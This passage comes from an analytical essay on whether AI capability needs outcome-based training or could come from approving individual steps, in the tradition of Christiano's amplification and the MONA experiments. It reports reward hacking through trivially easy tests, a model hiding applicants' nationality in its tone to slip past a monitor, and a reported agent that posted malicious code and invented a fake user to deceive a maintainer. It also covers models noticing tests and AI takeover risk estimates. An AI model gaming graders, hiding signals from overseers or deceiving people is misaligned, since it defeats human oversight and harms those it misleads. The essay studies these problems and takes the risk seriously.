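For example, suppose each of ten steps offers two options, the recorded attempts chose between them at random, and the new policy always takes the first. If the situation at each step is the same whatever came before, as when different routes lead through the same town, C is only 2. But a language model's situation is all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. Only one recorded attempt in 1,024 makes the same ten choices as the new policy, so C is 1,024. Jia and colleagues note that for models working token by token, their favorable kind of coverage essentially turns into the unfavorable kind. But standard guarantees for step rewards depend on the same kind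 of coverage, so this doesn't give judging steps a proven advantage.

The definition of a step reward matters more to the dispute than the rate. In the theorem, the step rewards add up to the outcome by definition. An overseer who approves a step because it makes sense is giving a reward that isn't defined by the outcome. The theorem compares two ways of learning the same goal, so it can't show whether sensible-looking steps would lead to equally good results.

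Another of their theorems concerns step scores like those of Setlur and colleagues, which measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Training on accurate scores of this kind leads to the same best policy as training on the outcome. When each step's effect is certain, this is because the changes along an attempt add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success, and that initial chance is the same for every attempt. Rewarding the chance of success itself at each step can lead to a worse policy.

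### MONA and its costs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method in which the overseer's judgment really does replace later outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step for its own reward and for everything that follows from it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, reinforces a step only for

its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

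The overseer has to base the approval on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the step led to. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer finds sensible in advance. Christiano had outlined a similar idea in 2014.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received one reward for writing valid tests for a programming task and another for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a better set of tests that it never saw. MONA used the same rewards, but passing the tests no longer reinforced how the model had written them, and the model wrote better programs despite a lower measured reward.

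In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

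Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen model finish the loan task after each rewrite and using its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back. Step scorers trained on final answers would probably have the same weakness. A cleverer overseer would not fully solve the problem either. If the approval came from a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the developer to unknowingly reward the cheating.

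MONA limits capability because it cannot reinforce a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Their experiments don't measure how much capability is lost this way, because they designed the tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating, and no task contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would fail to recognize.

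A simpler experiment gives some idea of the trade-off. An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgments, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do the task well, which also made it more likely to find the camera trick.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that just returned the expected values. Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using the method on current models because they expect that developers can detect and fix most reward hacking for now.

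### Deep Cogito's version of amplification

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco startup, says it trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's method. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes an amplification step that uses techniques like chain of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. None of these requires splitting a question into parts that a person could judge, so the amplification step is closer to the sampling methods described earlier than to Christiano's overseer.

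Deep Cogito released larger models in July. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the biggest, with 671 billion parameters, matched the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 with chains of thought 60% shorter. The company attributes this to a training signal on the thinking itself, which discourages the model from wandering before it reaches an answer. Deep Cogito had spent less than $3.5 million in total on its eight models up to then.

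Outcomes probably entered this training too. Deep Cogito writes that most developers use a signal based on the final output alone, while it "also" provides one for the thinking process. Outcomes could also enter through checking answers during amplification. Outside descriptions of the next version, v2.1, don't settle whether its training used outcomes. SiliconANGLE reports that the company grades individual steps, while OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, mentions "self play with reinforcement learning" in its listing, *Cogito v2.1 671B*.

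Sources also disagree about which model Deep Cogito started from. Its *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) says only that v2 and v2.1 build on a DeepSeek base model from November 2024. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* guesses that this was R1-Lite, which would already have had DeepSeek's outcome training. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry lists DeepSeek-V3-Base instead. The index is more likely to be right, because DeepSeek-V3-Base matches Cogito in size and Deep Cogito calls its starting model a base model.

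If so, Cogito v2 and R1 grew out of the same base model, which makes comparing them more informative than most such comparisons. The comparison would suggest that feedback on the thinking can save a lot of tokens. But R1 was already public, and Deep Cogito could have trained on text written by R1 or another outcome-trained model. The index lists no published data for the later training stages that would rule this out. Deep Cogito also hasn't published a version trained with step feedback alone, which would bear on Christiano's claim.

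### Models that call themselves

Neither MAKER nor the 2018 experiments show that a model can itself split up a problem. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model do this for long inputs. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model little beyond the input's length. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. With deeper recursion, those calls can split their pieces further.

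Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Input as a variable, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
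| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit into its input. On that task and the one about code, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with programs. Splitting the work among copies of the model added little, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did better on the code questions without calling copies (66.0 against 56.0). Splitting the work helped much more when the answer depended on almost every entry, or on almost every pair of entries. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

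With three levels of calls, the system cost an average of $0.39 per question about pairs, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. That is about 2.4 times as much, far less than the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought would be almost hopeless.

These results are the best evidence in this group that a model can work out for itself a useful way to divide a task. The divisions are probably fairly obvious, such as asking the same question about every slice of a list and combining the replies in code. Nobody judges the steps here either, although a person could read the code and the calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn a stricter form of recursion, in which each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only its answer. The copies in Christiano's HCH are similarly isolated.

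### Counting the outcome training already in the models

| System | Where the plan came from | Where outcomes could have entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 experiments | A hand-written program | Nowhere, apart from exact answers to the simplest questions |
| MAKER | The researchers' prompt | OpenAI's training of GPT-4.1-mini |
| MONA, programming task | The model | Gemini's earlier training and the reward for passing tests |
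| Cogito v2, 671B | The model | Probably a signal on final answers |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | GPT-5's outcome training |

MAKER's result could probably be achieved without any outcome training. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, small models without reasoning training made about as few mistakes per move as reasoning models did. A model that has learned mainly from text can easily follow a simple rule for one move.

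The MONA experiments show much less about where capability comes from. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already so good at the programming tasks that Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Training with MONA therefore restored a skill the model already had and kept the model from learning to cheat. The reward for the final step also still depended on an outcome, the number of tests passed.

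The recursive systems depend more heavily on their models. GPT-5 learned from outcomes, and planning a program that divides up a long text is the sort of skill that outcome training improves. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, struggled when they simply gave it the same tools. Training it to imitate 1,000 selected runs by the 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder raised its scores by a median of 28%. Imitation alone therefore taught it some of the skill of dividing a task, as Christiano would have hoped, but a much stronger model already had that skill. Coding models like Qwen3-Coder usually get part of their skill from being rewarded for working programs.

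Developers could run a cleaner experiment by starting with a base model trained on no text generated by outcome-trained models, like the one Microsoft built for MAI-Thinking-1. They would reward only steps that an overseer approved without knowing the result, then compare the model with a copy trained on outcomes with the same amount of computation. The tasks would need to have several sound moves at each point and no strategy in the prompt, so that the model could learn to plan only from the overseer's approval.

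## What do the two sides of the dispute make of the results?

Nobody has published a clean comparison between judging steps and training on outcomes, so people can still read the same results in opposite ways. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, whose view is close to Yudkowsky's, imagines an AI that could run a company for years or found a new branch of science. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it.

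Byrnes expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default, because a search for whatever maximizes an objective ignores everything the objective leaves out. If the objective is to make someone happy, drugging them may score well. An imitator doesn't have this tendency, because most of the people it copies aren't ruthless. Byrnes believes that today's language models get almost all their ability from imitating text during pretraining. He thinks they will probably stay close to human knowledge and a different kind of AI will overtake them, but developers might instead find a way to give them the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to be consequentialist.

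Christiano designed iterated amplification to avoid this choice by getting new capability from many imitators working together. A reader asked Byrnes about something similar, a group of competent adults who could keep notes but remembered only the past hour. Byrnes replied by imagining people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it in one-hour shifts. He argued that matrices, determinants and eigenvectors all depend on one another and take a newcomer much longer than an hour to get used to, so nobody would reach the frontier of the subject before the shift ended, however good the notes were.

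This example is Yudkowsky's Hessian-free example with different mathematics, and it has the same weakness. Language models already know linear algebra when each shift starts, and they can do a lot of thinking before the shift ends. The example applies better to concepts missing from a model's training data.

### The evidence for imitation

The three 2025 papers that Byrnes cites to play down outcome training support him less than they seem to. Karan and Du almost matched outcome training on MATH-500 just by sampling differently, but on a harder test by Zhang and colleagues, sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. Venhoff and colleagues closed 76% of the gap between base and trained models by steering the base models, but they used the trained models to determine when to steer. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with trained ones when given enough attempts,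 but Abdulsalam and colleagues later trained a model to solve problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

All of these experiments used fairly small models. At the frontier, GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier, but was far more capable. That difference would be very hard to explain if almost all capability came from pretraining. Some of it could come from imitation after pretraining, since AI companies pay for a lot of specially written expert data. But Byrnes's claim was specifically about pretraining, and one reader objected at the time that reinforcement learning already made up a growing share of training.

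The results are still consistent with a more modest claim, that models learn most of their individual steps from text and learn mainly from outcomes which ones to use. This claim is much less favorable to Byrnes's argument, because he uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their results.

Another reader doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only ways to learn. People learn a great deal from being surprised, without copying anyone or pursuing a goal. Prystawski and colleagues' models inferred relationships that never appeared in their training data by chaining ones that did. Neither example comes close to inventing a new science, but both show that a system can learn more than its teachers demonstrated without searching over outcomes.

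### Can models go far beyond human data?

Byrnes also argues that imitation can't take a model far past what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humanity invented writing, science and industry without an outside teacher, and he thinks today's language models could not do the same. The models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. If they kept what worked, this selection would gradually dilute what they had learned from people. The first half of this argument is Yudkowsky's point about the recurrent network, extended to a whole civilization.

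Yudkowsky himself has a higher opinion of imitation. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In its online supplement, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they argue that learning to predict people is enough, in principle, to surpass them. One reason is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist who types out a measurement only has to read it off an instrument, but a perfect predictor would have to work out what the instrument showed.

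In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also address the objection that AI produces new mathematics only by applying human techniques faster or more persistently. They reply that students can surpass their teachers this way, if the skills are general enough. They thought models at the time were still worse than the best people at the most visionary research.

Mathematical results from 2026 count against any claim that language models must stay close to human results. AI systems have settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and the invariant subspace problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The system improved its result twice before the final version passed the proof checker Lean.

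However, Byrnes had allowed for some of this in an interview about the essay, where he said a model might well come up with a major new concept if all the ingredients were already there. He doubted that it could then build on that concept for months while holding it only in its context window, the text a model can read at one time. Most of the 2026 proofs combine known ideas with one or two new ones, so they don't contradict him on this.

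Claude's work on invariant subspaces is a better test, because it built on a construction that another company's AI had published a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes agents also started from a theorem that other agents had just proved. AI systems can therefore build on each other's discoveries, at least for a couple of rounds. Linear algebra took many more rounds to develop, so the prediction about the sealed world remains untested.

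These results also cannot show how far imitation alone would go, because outcome training had already shaped reasoning models like these. They are awkward for Byrnes mainly because he expected something else to replace language models. The 2026 results look more like the case he thought less likely, in which developers successfully add consequentialism to language models.

### Did reasoning alone run out?

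Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has taken part in these debates for many years, asked about iterated amplification on the forum LessWrong. Dai had the impression that language models reason too poorly for amplification to raise their abilities without limit, even after training on nearly everything people have written, and that companies had turned to outcome training because of this. The problem might be in the models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked), or in reasoning itself, if no reasoner can keep improving just by consulting copies of itself. The exchange probably dates from July 2025 or later, since one reply mentions Kimi K2, a Chinese model released that month.

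One reply attributed the problem to a fixable weakness in the models but also described a limit on HCH, which is that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. It is often far easier to observe the world than to deduce what it must be like. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, however long anyone thinks about it.

Missing evidence would probably limit an amplified system working on Christiano's transit plan. But it does not explain the turn to outcome training, because some of the largest gains came in mathematics, where enough reasoning could in principle supply the answer. A known answer saves a model from having to work out which of many sound steps leads to a solution. This suggests that the obstacle was the models' poor judgment or the amount of computation required, rather than a limit on reasoning itself.

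It isn't clear that amplification reached a limit. DeepSeek gave up on step scorers and tree search because they were hard to build and easy to game, but neither was Christiano's method. No published experiment has run his method at large scale and found that it stopped improving.

Another reader could not see why amplification and outcome training would produce different results, since both make the words of successful answers more likely. But in outcome training an external check determines what counts as success, while in amplification the overseer judges it.

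The two methods have a lot in common. As someone replying to Dai noted, much of outcome training consists of taking a long time to work something out and then learning to do it faster. In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described reasoning models as a source of training data for their successors. The slow model solves a problem, and the next one learns to reach the solution more directly. This is amplification followed by distillation, with a filter that keeps only answers that pass a check.

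Without the filter or some extra thinking, the cycle would achieve nothing. Suppose that a model gives answer y with probability p(y), and a new model that learns from a very large sample of its answers gives y with probability q(y). The new model's average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable the old model is, and it doesn't depend on q. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p, so the best the new model can do is copy the old one exactly.

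Selecting among a model's outputs changes what a later model learns from. In *ai cannibalism*, Gwern considers a person who picks one output out of 1,024, which adds fewer than 10 bits of information (at most 8.6, by the earlier bound on best-of-n). That is tiny compared with the length of a document, but it can make an otherwise useless output worth learning from. Outputs can also be valuable because of the computation behind them. Processing a text can't add information about its source, but it can save a later model a lot of work in reaching the same conclusions.

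Iterated amplification relies on this second benefit, so it could work without a filter. Byrnes, in a related discussion, doubted that it would work for long, because the model would train on its own mistakes and become confident in them. Majority voting has a milder version of this problem. If a model learned to give its majority answer every time, every copy would agree and a second vote would change nothing. Further progress would need a better way to combine answers, or practice on some questions that improved the answers to others.

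### What outcome training might give up

Abram Demski saw the success of language models as good news for Christiano and the arrival of o1 as bad news. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), Demski observes that when someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to make paperclips, it doesn't suggest turning the solar system into paperclips. Demski had expected it to be harder to build a system that understood requests this well and acted on them as intended. In a comment, Demski wrote that this progress points toward "the Paul side" of some of Christiano's debates with Yudkowsky, but did not work out which ones.

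The best candidate is probably the starting point of amplification, for which Christiano needed weak agents that were useful and contained no problematic optimization. GPT-4 seemed to come close. But Demski acknowledges that Yudkowsky's warnings were about much more capable systems.

Demski objects that o1's training rewards any text that leads to better answers. That text might be sound reasoning, but it might also be a subtle way for the model to prompt itself, or even a private language. OpenAI (2024) confirmed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a chain of thought. It also saw a safety benefit, because o1 could reason about OpenAI's rules before answering and was better at resisting some known tricks for getting around them.

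The experiments support part of Demski's fear. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and outcome training often made the answers of Yu and colleagues' model depend less on its chain of thought. Fairly small changes to the training prevented much of this damage, but there is little evidence from the largest models.

Demski also argued with a reader who thought that training with very infrequent rewards would be too inefficient to compete. Demski suggested that a system might use tree search to learn hard mathematics, with a reward only for a complete formal proof. AlphaProof learned in much this way and did well at the Olympiad. But it received no reward on the hardest problems until it had trained on easier variants, which supports the reader's concern about infrequent rewards. The reader was mainly thinking of goals that take a year or more, and AlphaProof's results don't test training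 on those.

In December 2024, Nadav Brandes argued that people were confusing two choices. Developers can combine many calls to a model into a larger system, and they can use reinforcement learning to make the model itself more capable. Brandes considered the first fairly safe if the underlying model has learned mostly by predicting text, because such a model has little incentive to plan ahead or exceed human ability, and people can read what its copies write to each other. With outcome training, he argued, the reward for a whole sequence of words affects how the model chooses each word, so it learns to plan.

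Brandes's combined system is close to Christiano's 2018 proposal without the distillation. It also faces Yudkowsky's Chinese room objection. Brandes argues that the whole system is safe because each call is safe, an inference that Christiano specifically denied relying on.

An opponent of Brandes thought outcome training could make models safer at a given level of capability. The opponent compared two models that are equally good at a kind of arithmetic. The large one answers immediately, while the small one has learned through rewards to write out its steps and does more of its work in text that people can read. That is a good reason to prefer the small model if the text does produce the answer, but on many puzzles the answer from Yu and colleagues' model was largely fixed before the model began to reason.

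### What Soares and Christiano say now

If Soares is right, the source of a system's capability matters less than either Brandes or Demski thinks. In an earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants something are more or less the same thing. A chess program that wins no matter how its opponent plays is reliably steering the game toward checkmate, as if it wanted to win. An amplified system that could steer a long project around every obstacle would behave the same way, even if an overseer had approved each step.

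A critic of the essay agreed that more powerful systems would probably want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. The critic argued that a system that earns high reward in many situations is likely to want reward, or something closely tied to it. If so, training would matter a great deal, and a system that had never learned from outcomes could be both capable and safer. No experiment has yet distinguished between these two explanations, because the models that are best at long tasks have also had extensive outcome training.

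Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at around 10% and said there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

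Much of Christiano's concern is about training on scores. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his argument that models learn to get high scores rather than to help people, and are increasingly gaming the grading. His example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, then invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. In a later lecture, which Gibbs (2026) describes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he added that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust to what the tester seems to want. These behaviors come close to what he worried about in 2018, a search that attacks the process evaluating it.

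The results also bear on Byrnes's theory that imitating people keeps today's models from being ruthless. If he is right, an agent that deceives a stranger to finish its task suggests that training on outcomes already influences models more than he thought. But people set up fake accounts too, so a model could have learned to do this from text.

Christiano's remarks are not clearly a concession to Yudkowsky, because the systems that worry him are not amplified ones. He originally proposed amplification as a replacement for the kind of training those systems use, and its failure to catch on doesn't show that it couldn't have worked. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He wants developers to stop improving both pretraining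 and reinforcement learning for now, mainly because their security is too weak to keep the methods from being stolen.

According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. This approach keeps one part of iterated amplification, the use of earlier systems to help oversee later ones. But the earlier systems would now be trained on outcomes, whereas Christiano had wanted to start from agents with no problematic optimization.

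### Necessary or only cheaper?

The success of outcome training does not prove that capability requires it, though people often treat it as proof. Outcome training may have succeeded because it was cheaper, in which case a process that judges steps in advance could also have worked, but companies had no reason to pay for it. Capability requires outcome training only if no such process could have produced the same ability at any realistic cost.

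Several arguments about safety depend on this difference but don't settle it. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, proposes human imitation and myopia (the approach behind MONA) as ways to remove an AI's incentive to take control of its own reward, but says both appear to unavoidably reduce capability. One of Demski's readers ranked four kinds of systems, from ordinary pretrained models with a lot of software around them to models that reason without words, and predicted that each would be more capable and less safe than the one before. Brandes's opponent thought that models trained on web text would never be very good at long chains of reasoning without some reinforcement learning.

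The earlier ten-step example shows how much depends on price. With a perfect checker for final answers, a model needed about 93 steps to solve the problem, and with a perfect step checker it needed 12.5. Suppose that checking a final answer is free, as it nearly is with an answer key, and that judging a step costs h times as much as writing it. The two methods cost the same when

12.5 × (1 + h) = 93

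which gives h ≈ 6.4. A person's time costs far more than that compared with a few lines of model output, so checking answers wins easily. On the 50-step problem, however, h would have to reach about 56,000 before checking answers became cheaper.

Developers began with short problems that had answer keys, where outcome training saved the most resources relative to checking steps. Training then made individual steps more reliable, which made longer problems practical too. This history would look the same if the only advantage of outcome training were that it used fewer resources. The calculation favors the step checker, though, because it assumes that every sound step is useful.

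Some experiments suggest that outcomes were not necessary for moderately hard problems. Karan and Du got much of the gain without any reward, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that imitating written solutions worked better than rewards on competition problems. The case that outcomes are necessary is stronger for the hardest problems, where a base model's own ranking of possible next steps was little help in choosing one. An open problem also has no written solution to imitate. Mathematicians could follow the 9/4 proof once it existed, but nobody knows whether they would have approved its steps in advance.

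Whether outcome training is necessary or only cheaper may hardly matter to a company in a race. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless, and paying people to judge every step could easily be a bigger handicap. The difference matters much more to governments. If outcome training is only cheaper, an agreement that bound every developer could make the safer method viable despite its higher price. If it is necessary, the same agreement would also limit how capable AI could become. Cohen expects the safer methods to need international coordination for this reason, while Brandes regards weaker systems and slower progress as an advantage.
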